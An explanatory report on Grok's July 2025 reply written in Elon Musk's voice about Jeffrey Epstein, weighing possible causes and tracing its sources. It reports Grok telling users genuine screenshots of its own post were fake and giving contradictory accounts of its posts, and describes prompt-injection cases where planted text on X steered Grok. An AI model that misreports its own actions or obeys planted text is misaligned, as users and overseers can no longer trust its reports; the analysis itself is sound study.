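# Grok's first-person answer as Elon Musk to a question about Jeffrey Epstein, July 2025

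## What Grok posted on 6 July 2025 and how people reacted

On 6 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answered a question about Musk's contact with Jeffrey Epstein in the first person, as if Musk were writing. The answer appeared publicly on X (formerly Twitter), which xAI owned at the time. Screenshots spread, and the post disappeared within a day. Grok told some users who asked about it that the screenshots were fake, and apologised to others for a mistake.

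Musk also runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and earlier in 2025 he had headed a cost-cutting office for President Donald Trump. Epstein was an American financier who pleaded guilty in Florida in 2008 to prostitution offences, one of them involving a minor. He died in a New York jail in 2019 while awaiting trial on federal charges of trafficking underage girls. He knew many rich and famous people, who have since faced questions about whether and where they visited him.

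### The two posts

The question came from the X user @dodgemyspells, who had noticed a change in Grok's answers over the previous days, according to Sauertieg's BroBible article *Elon Musk Seemingly Caught Editing Grok AI Answers*. *Now Grok is lying about its own posts* (2025) quotes the question as "is there evidence of elon musk having interacted with jeffrey epstein". It appeared in Spitfire News, the newsletter of the journalist Kat Tenbarge, who followed the episode as it happened.

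MSNBC's *Elon Musk has created an AI monster* (2025) reproduces a version of Grok's reply that is about 370 characters long. The reply began impersonally, with "Yes, limited evidence exists", then switched to the first person with "I visited Epstein's NYC home once briefly (~30 min) with my ex-wife". It dated the visit to the early 2010s and gave curiosity as the reason. According to the reply, Musk saw nothing improper, turned down invitations to Epstein's island, and had no advisory role or closer tie. The reply also mentioned a 2023 subpoena for documents in a lawsuit involving the bank JP Morgan, "but I've never been accused of wrongdoing". It ended by denying that Musk knew Ghislaine Maxwell, apart from a photograph she had intruded on. Maxwell was an associate of Epstein whom a jury convicted in 2021 of helping him abuse girls.

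The words "I", "my" and "I've" turn this into a statement by Musk. The rest could appear in an ordinary summary of what the press had written about him. The opening suits an outside observer better, since Musk would not need evidence of his own visit. Phrases with no subject, such as "saw nothing inappropriate", would fit either speaker.

In a second post, which NBC News found still online when it wrote about the episode, Grok again spoke as Musk, this time to deny having given Epstein a tour of Tesla and SpaceX. eWeek's *Everything to Know About Grok 4* reports that many testers found the updated Grok sometimes answered as Musk, but Gizmodo (2025), VentureBeat and MSNBC all use the reply about Epstein's New York home as their example.

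### How Grok produces a public reply

Grok is a chat service built on a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting one plausible word after another. The version answering on X that weekend was Grok 3. People can talk to it privately, and since 7 March 2025 they have also been able to bring it into a public conversation by writing "@grok" in a post. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, collected 169,137 of these requests from that spring, along with the replies. Four in five requests were made in existing threads. The most common kind, at 37%, was a plain request for information, much like the question about Musk and Epstein.

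When somebody tags the @grok account, the software puts together a text for the model to read. The text starts with the system prompt, the standing instructions that xAI gives the model before any question. It also includes the user's post, the conversation around it, and the results of a search of X and the web, a step called retrieval. The model writes an answer based on all of this, and the account posts it under the question. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), an explainer for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, gives the length limit as 450 characters, which helps explain the terse style.

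*Fact-check?* (2026), a study of about 30,000 requests in which users asked Grok to verify a post, found that the median wait for a reply was 59 seconds, and half of the replies took between 45 and 75 seconds. That leaves very little time for a person to read an answer before it is posted. The study also found that only 30.4% of the answers named a source or gave a link. The Epstein reply did neither, so readers had no way to tell where the details about the half-hour visit and the ex-wife had come from.

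xAI has a second use for the same account, which is to post statements of its own. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) quotes one from 8 July that begins "We are aware of recent posts made by Grok". Machine-written replies and messages from the company thus appear under one name and one picture. It was not absurd, then, for people to wonder who had typed the answer about Epstein.

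### Why people were watching

Most of Grok's public replies get few views; Bobek and colleagues put the median at 44. Grok posted this one on a weekend when users were testing the chatbot, and it was about a subject that Musk himself had put in the news.

On Friday 4 July Musk had announced, "We have improved @Grok significantly", and told users they should notice a difference. Gizmodo reported that the post quickly gathered nearly 50 million views, and people went looking for the difference. Some complained that Grok had swung to the right, which Fortune (2025) connected with a change to the system prompt.

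The subject was the "Epstein files", the US government's records of its investigations into Epstein. In early June, during a public quarrel with Trump, Musk had alleged that Trump was named in the files and had written, "That is the real reason they have not been made public". The White House rejected this. *Is Donald Trump in the Jeffrey Epstein files?* (Sherman, 2025) notes that the Justice Department had released a first batch in February, which contained nothing new and did not implicate Trump in wrongdoing. As calls for disclosure grew, Musk used X to encourage the public's questions, according to The Hill's *Musk fuels clamor for Epstein files*. By 17 July, he had posted or reposted criticism of Trump's handling of the files more than 35 times since the previous day, according to *'It's a cover up'* (Steakin, 2025), an ABC News report. He had also brought Grok into the argument.

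That burst came after the reply of 6 July, so it cannot explain the interest in that reply. But in June, a month earlier, Musk had accused the president of hiding a connection to Epstein, and he could expect someone to ask about any connection of his own.

### The order of events

Few of the events of that Sunday carry an exact time. These are the ones that can be placed:

- **Early on Sunday morning, 6 July:** Grok posts the first-person reply, according to Spitfire News, and it goes viral.
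- **At some point on 6 July:** Grok posts a correction that calls the first-person wording a "phrasing error". Gizmodo reproduces this post with its date.
- **Almost a day after the reply:** the original disappears, again according to Spitfire News.
- **00:31 UTC on 7 July, still 8:31 on Sunday evening in New York:** Tenbarge writes on the social network Bluesky that the reply is gone and that Grok is calling the screenshots fabricated.

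Based on Tenbarge's timestamp, the reply stayed up for at most about twenty and a half hours, if "early Sunday morning" means morning on the US East Coast. xAI has not said who or what removed it. Deleting a post requires control of the account or of X itself, and xAI had both.

The order of the apologies and denials is less clear. Spitfire News reported that Grok first apologised for a "slip", then the post disappeared, and then the denials began. According to Gizmodo, Grok first called the screenshot manipulated and apologised after users produced more proof. Both accounts may be accurate, because Grok answers each user separately, and with many people asking about the same screenshot, one could have received an apology while another received a denial. Neither account gives a time for every reply, so any single sequence would be guesswork.

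### Whether the post was real

Readers who had seen only a screenshot had some reason to doubt it, because Grok was disowning the post and screenshots of X posts are easy to fake. Tenbarge, however, had a screen recording that showed the original post, and a recording of a page in use is much harder to forge than a still image.

Grok's apologies also suggest that the reply was genuine, though they are weaker evidence because a chatbot can apologise for something it never did. One is still useful because it was a public, dated post that repeated the substance of the deleted reply with the pronouns changed. NBC News, Gizmodo and Business Insider all reported the reply as genuine. The copies in circulation agree almost word for word, apart from typing slips such as "one" for "once" in Sauertieg's transcription, but they may all come from the same image, so their agreement proves little.

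The second post is probably the best corroboration. It was still on X when NBC News wrote its story, so readers could open the reply in which Grok spoke as Musk about Epstein instead of relying on a screenshot.

This evidence shows that Grok published the words, but not what the model had read beforehand. Posts can contain text that other users do not see, and screenshots and recordings do not show the search results that went into an answer.

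### What people made of it

Many readers took the first-person answer to mean that Musk had written it himself. In a 7 July post embedded in TechTrendsKE's *Grok's AI Reality Distortion* (2025), one X user wrote that Musk "took control of Grok to do damage control" and did not hide that it was him. Sauertieg suspected that Musk had either answered personally or coded a specific answer into Grok for questions about Epstein. The article acknowledged that the bot might have malfunctioned, but called Epstein an "oddly specific topic" on which to start using the first person.

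Gizmodo discussed the reply under "A Bot with an Identity Crisis", as one of several faults in the product that weekend. MSNBC's columnist counted it among the outputs that seemed to reflect Musk's personal interests, but admitted not understanding the mechanics well enough to say what had happened. Others suspected that the system prompt was the cause. The AI researcher Ryan Moulton, quoted by VentureBeat, wondered whether Musk had added an instruction to reply from Musk's viewpoint. Read's *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* interpreted the reply as a chatbot trying very hard to be like its owner.

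Tenbarge was more concerned about the denials than the pronouns. She argued in Spitfire News that people treat chatbots as authorities, which gives the companies behind them a way to rewrite the past. She had a recording of this reply, but she asked what had happened with the rest of the 15.5 million posts that, by her count, Grok had made since November 2023.

The reply received modest press coverage. OECD's *Grok AI Spreads Politically Biased and Antisemitic Content After 'Improvements'* (2025), an entry in the organisation's monitor of AI incidents, lists dozens of articles from those days. Most of the headlines concern Grok's remarks about Jewish executives in Hollywood, or its claim that budget cuts had caused deaths in the Texas floods. Futurism and BroBible both mentioned Epstein in their headlines on 7 July. A day later Grok was praising Hitler on X, and that scandal overshadowed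 the Epstein reply. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists the MSNBC column that quotes the reply in full under its entry for the antisemitic posts.

### The company's silence

xAI did not answer the reporters who asked. Gizmodo and VentureBeat each closed their articles by noting that the company had not immediately responded, and NPR got nothing from either X or xAI. "Phrasing error", the nearest thing to an official explanation in the coverage, came from Grok's automated replies.

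Musk and xAI made statements later that week, but about other matters. The @grok account's statement of 8 July, about Grok's antisemitic posts, promised to remove "inappropriate posts" and to block hate speech before Grok published it. Musk's comment of 9 July, reported by CBS News, was also about the antisemitic posts. On 12 July xAI published a longer account of what had gone wrong, which Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, reproduced on his blog. xAI traced the problem to particular lines in Grok's instructions and said it had noticed "undesired responses" on the morning of 8 July. By then the reply about Epstein had been gone for more than a day. No later explanation of that reply from Musk or xAI is known.

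## Why the answer came out in Musk's voice

Almost every claim in the first-person reply was already public, so Grok needed no private knowledge to write it. Musk and his spokeswoman had made most of the claims between 2019 and 2023, and the rest were in news reports. It is harder to explain why Grok wrote as Musk. Nobody outside xAI has seen the text the model received before it answered, so any explanation has to be inferred from the reply's wording, Grok's other posts that weekend and the dates on which xAI changed Grok's instructions.

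### Where the claims came from

Musk gave his fullest account of Epstein to Vanity Fair in 2019. Byline Times' *Big Tech Helped Elon Musk Meet Jeffrey Epstein Four Times After Conviction* quotes him on the visit to Epstein's house, and Futurism's *Island Dressing* quotes his remark about the island. The "Talulah" he mentions is his ex-wife, the actress Talulah Riley.

More material dates from May 2023, when the US Virgin Islands was suing JPMorgan over its dealings with Epstein and a court order required Musk to hand over any documents he had about Epstein's trafficking. *Elon Musk blasts subpoena over his ties to deceased sex trafficker* (Hetzner, 2023) reproduced Musk's angry response and a 2020 post about Maxwell.

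| Wording in Grok's reply | Earlier wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "once briefly (~30 min) with my ex-wife in the early 2010s" | Musk, 2019: "for about 30 minutes in the middle of the afternoon with Talulah" (Byline Times) | "Several years ago" became "the early 2010s", and Riley lost her name |
| "out of curiosity" | Musk, 2019: "she was curious about meeting this strange person for a novel" (Byline Times) | The curiosity moved from Riley to Musk |
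| "saw nothing inappropriate" | Musk, 2019: "We did not see anything inappropriate at all, apart from weird art" (Byline Times) | "We" and the art disappeared |
| "declined island invites" | Musk, 2019: "He tried repeatedly to get me to visit his island. I declined" (Futurism) | Epstein's persistence disappeared |
| "No advisory role or deeper ties" | Spokeswoman, 2019: "It is incorrect to say that Epstein ever advised Elon on anything" (Byline Times); Musk, 2023: "never advised me on anything whatsoever" (Hetzner) | A denial of advice grew into a denial of any closer tie |
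| "I've never been accused of wrongdoing" | A reporter on the 2023 court order: "it did not accuse him of any wrongdoing" (Hetzner) | A remark about one document became Musk's claim about his whole past |
| "Deny knowing Ghislaine Maxwell beyond a photobomb" | Musk, 2020: "Don't know Ghislaine at all. She photobombed me once" (Hetzner) | The party where it happened disappeared |

Most of these changes look like ordinary shortening, but the change of motive makes Musk look worse. Musk had said he visited because Riley was doing research for a novel. Grok left out the novel and gave Musk's own curiosity as the reason he went to the house of a convicted sex offender.

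The advisory role that the answer denied had also come up before. Epstein had hinted to a journalist that he was involved in Tesla's affairs, but the journalist judged in The Irish Times' *The day Jeffrey Epstein told me he had dirt on powerful people* that Epstein had embellished his role. The US Justice Department later released documents that contradict parts of Musk's account, but in July 2025 a search would have turned up mainly his denials.

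Two phrases in Grok's reply probably came from reporters' descriptions of Musk rather than his own quotations. Musk called Riley by her first name, while reporters identified her as his ex-wife, as Financial Advisor did when it summarised the Vanity Fair story. The closest match for "I've never been accused of wrongdoing" is a reporter's sentence about the court order. The likely sources have "his" or "him" where the reply has "my" or "I", so copying Musk's quotations word for word would not explain the first person in these phrases.

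### How a summary loses its speaker

The simplest explanation is that the "I" came from Musk's quoted statements and stayed in when Grok shortened them. His sentence about the visit, cut down to its core, can appear in three forms:

- As a quotation: Musk told Vanity Fair, "I was at [Epstein's] house in Manhattan for about 30 minutes."
- As a third-person summary: Musk was at Epstein's house in Manhattan for about 30 minutes.
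- As a summary that has dropped the speaker: I was at Epstein's house in Manhattan for about 30 minutes.

To summarize the quotation correctly, a writer has to remove "Musk told Vanity Fair" and change "I" to "Musk". The last version only removes the attribution. Every fact in it still matches the quotation, but "I" now refers to whoever posts it.

A single wrong word could explain the whole reply, because a language model predicts each word from the text so far, including what it has already written. Grok's reply opened with "Yes, limited evidence exists" and a colon, which could introduce either a summary or a quotation. If the search results contained Musk's statements, "I" was a plausible next word. After "I visited", the grammatical continuation was "my ex-wife", even if the source had "his ex-wife". Keeping to the first person would also turn a reporter's remark about Musk into "I've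 never been accused", which would explain why the reply included phrases that Musk never used.

Grok's later correction fits this account. Gizmodo reproduces the correction, which begins "Elon Musk visited Epstein's NYC home briefly once (~30 min) with his ex-wife", so Grok could evidently write the same material in the first or third person.

The clipped style may also have contributed to the first-person voice, because leaving out an attribution such as "Musk told Vanity Fair in 2019 that" saves about 35 of the 450 characters allowed. But the limit cannot have forced the omission, since the reply left about 80 characters unused and "Musk" is only three letters longer than "I".

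The second first-person post, about a tour of Tesla and SpaceX, is the best support for this explanation. Byline Times quotes an earlier denial by Musk: "To the best of our knowledge, he never toured SpaceX." So for both known posts, a search could have found a first-person statement by Musk.

On other subjects, Grok wrote about Musk as a separate person. The Verge's article *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* describes a series of replies from Saturday 5 July in which Grok blamed deaths in the Texas floods on cuts to the weather services, "pushed by Musk's DOGE", the cost-cutting office that Musk had headed. Gizmodo found no credible reports to support the claim, but Grok referred to Musk in the third person and gave him part of the blame. Grok would probably not have carried over the word "I" from a source there, because the question was about the floods and an answer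 could draw on news reports instead of Musk's statements about himself.

Chatbots routinely summarise what people have told reporters, usually without speaking as those people. If Grok had a general weakness in handling quotations, it should have answered in other people's voices too, and earlier. But the first-person answers that the press reported from that weekend were all in Musk's voice, and Sauertieg thought that Grok had never done this before when asked about him.

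### A hidden instruction

A change to Grok that weekend would explain the timing, and Musk had just announced an improved version. VentureBeat quotes Ryan Moulton's guess that Musk had added "reply from the viewpoint of Elon Musk" to make the chatbot less "woke".

The instruction, as Moulton worded it, could explain both first-person posts. But it would also apply to every other answer, and the flood replies do not read like answers from Musk's viewpoint. Neither does the opening of the Epstein reply, which treats his visit as something to establish from evidence. Under that instruction, Grok would be expected to answer in Musk's voice far more often than the press could show, despite eWeek's mention of many testers.

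A narrower instruction is harder to rule out. If xAI had told Grok to rely on Musk's public statements when a question concerned him, Grok would have had his denials to draw on in both known cases, and the instruction would not have affected the flood replies. The length limit would still explain the clipped style. VentureBeat reports that the prompts xAI had published included a similar instruction to "directly draw from and emulate Elon's public statements and style".

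If the line VentureBeat reported was in the prompts, it would largely explain the reply. But the other coverage of the July prompts does not mention it. The Verge, Fortune and PolitiFact all quoted instructions about media bias or political incorrectness, and an instruction to imitate Musk would have been a much bigger story. A few days later, Read noted that nobody had been able to find a prompt behind Grok's habit of looking up Musk's views. The line therefore needs a second source before it can be treated as strong evidence.

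Outsiders can also give Grok instructions through posts on X. In February 2025 Willison described a trick by the X user Fabian Stelzer, who posted a made-up word together with a request for a haiku, written in unusual characters. When a later question contained the made-up word, Grok searched X, found the post and answered with a haiku. Willison noted that Grok 3 apparently searched for relevant posts for every response, which left it open to this kind of interference.

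Somebody could have planted an instruction to answer as Musk in the same way, in a post about him and Epstein, but no such post has come to light. Stelzer's trick is still relevant because it shows Grok 3 treating a stranger's words in a search result as if the user had typed them. Mistaking a quoted speaker for oneself is a different error, but both involve attributing words to the wrong person or source.

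### What Grok's known instructions contained, and when

xAI did change Grok's published system prompt on the day of the reply. The Verge puts the change at 7:01pm Eastern time on Sunday 6 July. By then the reply, which Spitfire News dates to early that morning, had already gone viral.

Other reports date the update less exactly. NPR also gives Sunday. The Decoder, summarising a New York Times analysis, reports that by 6 July Grok had been told to be "politically incorrect". *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) gives Monday 7 July, citing Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI. VentureBeat suggests the published prompts may have caused the first-person answers, which is possible only if Grok was using them before xAI published them.

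The new lines in Grok's system prompt may have been in use when it wrote the reply, or they may have arrived twelve hours too late to affect it. xAI published its prompts by hand on the code-sharing site GitHub. The man who announced the release, apparently an xAI employee, wrote that the company had "pushed the system prompt earlier today", which shows when the prompt was published but not when Grok began to use it. Musk had announced improvements to Grok on Friday, and users were complaining about odd answers well before Sunday evening.

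The instructions are a weak explanation because nothing in them concerns Musk or the first person. They told Grok to look for sources "representing all parties", to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. At most, they might have had an indirect effect. A model told to treat the media as biased and to look for sources from all parties may rely more on what Musk said about himself. Its sources would then include more of his first-person statements, but it would still have to mistakenly write "I" instead of "he".

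xAI blamed a separate set of instructions for Grok's antisemitic posts of 8 July. In its statement of 12 July, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes, xAI traced the posts to an update that had accidentally restored some old instructions. It ran ablation tests, removing parts of the system to see whether the behaviour changed, and singled out three instructions. One told Grok to be unafraid of offending "people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone and context of a post, and the third began, "Reply to the post just like a human".

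That last line cannot explain why Grok talked about an ex-wife, because the faulty update began after the Epstein reply. xAI put the start of the update at about 11pm Pacific time on Monday 7 July, which was 2am on Tuesday in New York, and Engadget reports that it ran for 16 hours. The reply had been gone for more than 29 hours when the update began. Read places the reply in the early stages of Grok's antisemitic outburst, but on xAI's dates the faulty update came about two days after the reply.

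This rules out the 7 July update as the cause, but not every unpublished instruction. Willison pointed out that the line about offending people had never appeared in the prompts on GitHub, so xAI was giving Grok unpublished instructions, at least on 8 July. The published prompts contain no line about Musk, which is evidence, but not proof, that Grok had no such instruction.

### Somebody at the keyboard

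Sauertieg suspected that Musk had typed or planted the answer, which was possible because xAI could post from the account by hand. But the text does not read like Musk's work. Its opening sounds like an outside observer, and Musk would probably not have forgotten the novel, which was his explanation for being in the house.

The abbreviations also suggest that Grok wrote the reply, which uses "~30 min" and "docs" and packs its facts into fragments. Grok's replies about the flood, which nobody suspects Musk of writing, are just as dense, as in the claim that cuts had "slashed funding 30% and staff 17%". A person imitating Grok could write this way too, but would presumably have avoided "I".

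It is more plausible that someone planted the answer than that someone typed it. An employee might have pasted in Musk's talking points without changing the pronouns. "Deny knowing Ghislaine Maxwell", which TechIssuesToday called an "odd instruction", could be part of such a briefing.

But "Deny" can also be read more simply as short for "I deny", since the reply drops its subjects elsewhere, as in "saw nothing inappropriate". A summary about Musk would have used "Denies". "Deny" therefore suggests that Grok stayed in the first person to the end of the reply, as it would after an early slip. This explanation doesn't require anyone to have written a briefing.

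The second post is evidence against a person having typed the answer, since that person would have had to make the same revealing mistake twice and leave one of the posts online. Planted talking points could account for both posts, but that theory would still have to explain why the answer attributed Riley's curiosity to Musk, an error more typical of a bad summary than of text his own staff had prepared. The flood replies are weaker evidence here because, although they show that nobody was protecting Musk across the whole account, a planted answer about Epstein would not have affected them.

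### A model confusing itself with its owner

Read credits Wyatt Walls, who tests language models, with noticing an intense identification with Musk in Grok's strange answers that week. Read argues that Grok's training text surely included a good deal about its supposed resemblance to Musk, and that the model may have come to imitate him. This would explain why Grok spoke as Musk and not as anyone else, which a carried-over pronoun does not explain.

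Walls took the reply as a hint that xAI had quietly put Grok 4 on X before announcing it later that week. Grok 4 did turn out to look up Musk's opinions, but that behavior only loosely resembles the Epstein reply. Read notes that it did so when users asked it questions in the second person, such as whom "you" support in an election. The user who asked about Epstein requested evidence about "elon musk" in the third person, which gave Grok no reason to consult its own identity. Willison attributed that week's trouble on X to Grok 3.

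A lasting confusion about identity also fits poorly with Grok's other answers. A model that believed it was Musk would probably not write "Musk's DOGE" or blame him for deaths. When users challenged the reply, Grok answered that it was "an AI by xAI, not Elon". If Grok was confused, the confusion varied with the text in the model's context. It also would not explain the clipped style, which Grok used whether or not it was speaking as Musk.

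xAI has since described a fault of roughly this kind in Grok 4. On 15 July, in a statement that Willison reproduces, the company explained that users who asked Grok for its surname had received bad answers. Having no surname, the model searched the internet, and it picked up a meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". xAI changed the instructions so that Grok would "represent the identity you already know, not an externally-defined one". This was a newer model and a different question, but it is a case, admitted by the company, of Grok finding a description on the web and adopting it as its own identity.

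The most likely explanation is that Grok carried over the "I" from its search results, and that its many associations with Musk, its owner, made it less likely to change the word to "Musk". This accounts for both known posts and for the third-person flood replies without a secret instruction or a person typing the answers. It does not explain why the problem surfaced that weekend, so an unpublished change to Grok remains a real possibility.

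Asking Grok the same question about Bill Gates, who has also faced questions about meeting Epstein, could have helped identify the cause at the time. An answer of "I met Epstein" would have suggested a general fault in how Grok handled quotations. If it made this mistake only for Musk, Grok's identity or an instruction would be the more likely cause. The reports from that weekend mention no such test. xAI could also rerun the original question with the same search results, removing one instruction at a time, as it did for the posts of 8 July, but it has published no such analysis of this reply.

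## Why Grok denied the post, and what its correction left standing

Grok gave two incompatible accounts of the first-person reply. In some answers it denied that the post had ever existed. Spitfire News recorded Grok telling one user, "The screenshot is fake", and another, "I'm not lying—the screenshot is fabricated". In other answers Grok acknowledged the post and apologised for a "slip", a "rare glitch in phrasing" or a "phrasing error".

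Grok's apologies are consistent with each other but explain very little. In the one that Gizmodo reproduces, Grok described the error as "outputting in first person", which restates the mistake without explaining its cause. The denials did include a reason, "I don't respond in first person as Elon". That is true of nearly everything Grok posts, but it doesn't show whether this post was an exception.

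### Two authors under one name

All these explanations came from Grok's automated replies, so it is wrong to say that xAI called the post a phrasing error. The chatbot and the company are easy to confuse because xAI also posts its own statements from the @grok account.

Two messages from the evening of 8 July, after Grok had praised Hitler, show how hard it is to tell Grok's output from xAI's statements. According to PolitiFact, at around 6pm Eastern time Grok blamed its posts on "an earlier model iteration". About an hour later, the account announced that it was "actively working to remove the inappropriate posts". PolitiFact attributes both messages to Grok, but AP News' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* (2025) attributes the second to xAI. AP's attribution is more plausible because the message described steps that xAI was taking.

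The 6pm explanation, which blamed an older version of the model, also turned out to be wrong, or at least xAI later came to a different conclusion. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes a later statement, again from the @grok account, in which the company traced the fault to a code path "independent of the underlying language model".

The confusion was still possible a year later, in August 2026, when some users of Grok's own website received paragraphs of gibberish. Сизов (2026), in *Grok продовжує надсилати користувачам нісенітниці*, a Ukrainian summary of TechCrunch's reporting, treats a reply from the @grok account as confirmation of the fault, while noting that xAI had not answered a request for comment. In that reply, Grok called the gibberish a rare, temporary glitch and pointed to xAI's status page, which listed every service as working.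 The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) reported that xAI "said services remained operational". That statement may come from the status page, which belongs to xAI, or from the chatbot.

### How Grok could deny and admit the same post

A person who denies writing something and then apologises for it has changed their story. Grok can do both without any change of mind, because it writes each reply separately:

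1. A user posts a screenshot and tags @grok. The software puts together a new text for the model, as it does for every request.
2. The model reads this text with no memory of writing the original reply. It can know about that reply only if the new text includes it.
3. If the user asks directly under the original, the thread probably contains it, and the model can read the "I" for itself. In another thread, it may have only a picture or somebody's description.
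4. A search of X might find the original while it is online. After the deletion the search finds nothing, just as it would if the post had never existed.
5. The model writes a plausible answer to what it has read. If it finds no trace of the post, a fake screenshot is a reasonable guess. If it can read the post, or several users insist and offer proof, an apology fits better.

The contradictory replies are on record, and language models generally retain nothing between requests unless the software supplies it. The rest of the explanation is inference, because xAI has not published the text Grok was given for any of these replies, and it is unclear whether @grok could look up its own past posts that weekend.

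Deletion probably does not explain every denial. Gizmodo reports that Grok made a denial before the correction of 6 July, when the original post may still have been online. If so, Grok either did not look for the post or failed to find it.

User pressure probably led to some of the apologies. On 9 July, in a comment quoted by PolitiFact, Musk called Grok "too compliant to user prompts". He was talking about the antisemitic posts, but a chatbot that is too compliant would also apologise easily, whether or not it had done anything wrong.

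xAI is not known to have told Grok to deny the post, and the denials can be explained without such an instruction. Tenbarge did not allege one, though she worried about companies rewriting the past. In her order of events, the denials began after the deletion, which would fit an instruction from xAI. Gizmodo's order fits it badly, because Grok later published a correction under its own name.

### How well models explain themselves

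A chatbot's explanation of why it wrote something is also generated text, and research on other models suggests that such explanations can be inaccurate. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model roughly estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

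Models have some access to their own workings. Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes planting a concept in a model's internal activity and asking whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. In another test, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into a model's answer and asked whether it had meant to write it. The model usually called the word an accident, but when he also planted the matching concept in its earlier activity, it more often accepted the word as intentional and invented a reason for it.

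These experiments tested Claude, so they do not measure how well Grok 3 could explain itself. But even a model that was good at this would have had trouble explaining the Epstein reply, because a new request does not normally carry over the internal activity behind an old answer and may not include the search results that answer used. Grok could therefore identify "I" as the wrong word without having the information needed to explain why it had written it.

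Forbes' *Analysis Of Grok’s Epstein Comments Show How This AI Chatbot Is Learning* (2025) provides an example from the same month. Forbes found at least 106 posts in which Grok wrote that Epstein "didn't kill himself", and others in which it accepted the official finding of suicide. When reporters asked about the discrepancy, Grok blamed a system upgrade "around July 8". About 80% of the posts dated from 8 July, but the first appeared on 6 July, before the faulty update. Grok also denied endorsing the claim, although in one post it had written "My theory?" and called the death "a blatant hit job".

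The statement ended with an offer to analyse specific posts if Forbes supplied them. Grok had written several paragraphs explaining why it made the posts, though it apparently could not look them up.

### Three other cases

In June 2025 Grok made the opposite mistake and judged a fake post to be real. A screenshot appeared to show Musk replying "Just like I took your wife" to the White House aide Stephen Miller, whose wife had gone to work for Musk. The fact-check *Elon Musk Did NOT Respond 'Just like I took your wife'* (Miller, 2025) quotes Grok's verdict: "the evidence leans toward the post being real but removed". Grok argued that the joke, the engagement figures and the supposed deletion all matched Musk's habits.

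The fact-checker instead traced the image to an account that described itself as posting memes and satire, and searched an index that can retain deleted posts. Musk also denied writing the post in the image. Grok had no original to read in June, and probably none for at least some of its denials in July. Both times, it relied on what seemed typical of the supposed author. Musk often deletes posts, so Grok treated the fake one as real in June. In July it treated its own post as fake because it does not normally speak as Musk.

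X briefly suspended Grok's own account in August 2025. RTHK's *AI chatbot Grok left smarting by Gaza 'genocide' row* (2025) reports that Grok told users it was suspended for accusing Israel and the United States of genocide in Gaza. NDTV's *Elon Musk's Grok Account Briefly Suspended On X?* quotes another answer, in which Grok attributed the suspension to antisemitic responses, and a third that closely resembles the July denials: "I'm back and was never suspended. The screenshot is fake".

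Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said "Grok doesn't actually know why it was suspended". He had an interest in playing down the Gaza explanation, so his statement does not disprove it. But Grok's answers could not all be right, and a user who saw only one could not tell that there were others. PC Gamer thought Grok was repeating the kind of reason people usually give for a suspension, which would explain why each answer sounded reasonable.

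Grok gave a better explanation of its behavior in August 2026, when it blamed prompt injection after users had induced it to make false and lurid accusations against Musk and call for his assassination. In prompt injection, as with Stelzer's haiku, a model treats text planted in its reading material as part of its task. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) reports that Grok had repeated text from users' profiles. Readers could trust Grok's explanation because reporters had found the text there. Grok may also have had the profile text in its context when users asked, which would have made the cause easy to identify, though a good guess would have looked the same.

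### What the correction changed

The correction of 6 July changed the pronouns and dropped "out of curiosity", the motive Grok had wrongly given Musk. But it kept the claims that Musk had visited Epstein's house only once, "saw nothing inappropriate, and declined island invites", and the line "No deeper ties".

The corrected version still relied on Musk's claims about himself, but it stated them in a neutral voice without attributing them to him. Readers of the first-person version could at least tell whose side of the story it was. A proper correction would have said that, according to Musk, he visited once and declined invitations to the island. That wording would have stayed accurate whatever emerged later.

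### What the released documents show

Democrats on the House Oversight Committee released the first of the later documents, records from Epstein's estate, in September 2025. Roytburg and Rogelberg (2026), in *Elon Musk and Jeffrey Epstein emailed each other for years*, quote a 2014 reminder from Epstein's assistant: "Elon Musk to island Dec. 6 (is this still happening?)". Musk responded, "This is false". In another post, quoted by Fortune (2026), he wrote that Epstein had tried to get him to the island "and I REFUSED".

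The Justice Department released far more documents on 30 January 2026. They included 16 emails between Musk and Epstein from 2012 and 2013, according to *Elon Musk’s Emails to Jeffrey Epstein Revealed in Latest Document Release* (Schneid, 2026). In the emails, the two men discussed two holiday visits to Epstein's island.

For the first, Epstein invited Musk in September 2012, and Musk answered, "Sounds good, will try to make it". In November Musk proposed dates after Christmas and asked, "What day/night will be the wildest party on your island?" On Christmas Day he thanked Epstein for the invitation but wrote that "a peaceful island experience is the opposite of what I'm looking for". On 2 January 2013 he told Epstein the logistics would not work.

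The second plan began in November 2013. According to Roytburg and Rogelberg, Epstein asked whether Musk would come to the Caribbean at Christmas, and Musk answered, "Yes". In December Musk asked whether there was a good time to visit, and Epstein offered to send a helicopter. This time Epstein canceled, saying his schedule would keep him in New York, and Musk replied, "No problem". The emails do not establish that Musk ever went to the island, and Schneid finds no indication in them that he did anything wrong.

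Musk appeared to accept that the emails were genuine. He wrote on 31 January that he had "very little correspondence with Epstein and declined repeated invitations", and that detractors could misinterpret some of the emails. He gave a slightly different account in early February. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Musk asked Epstein for ‘the wildest party’* (2026) quotes him as saying, "I came to my senses and declined to go". Unlike "declined island invites", that wording allows for his earlier interest.

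Grok's phrase is partly right. Musk pulled out of the first trip and turned down other invitations, including one to New York in September 2013. But he had also accepted invitations and asked for dates, and Epstein cancelled the second trip. "No deeper ties" is too vague to disprove, but it poorly describes more than a year of friendly emails and plans to meet.

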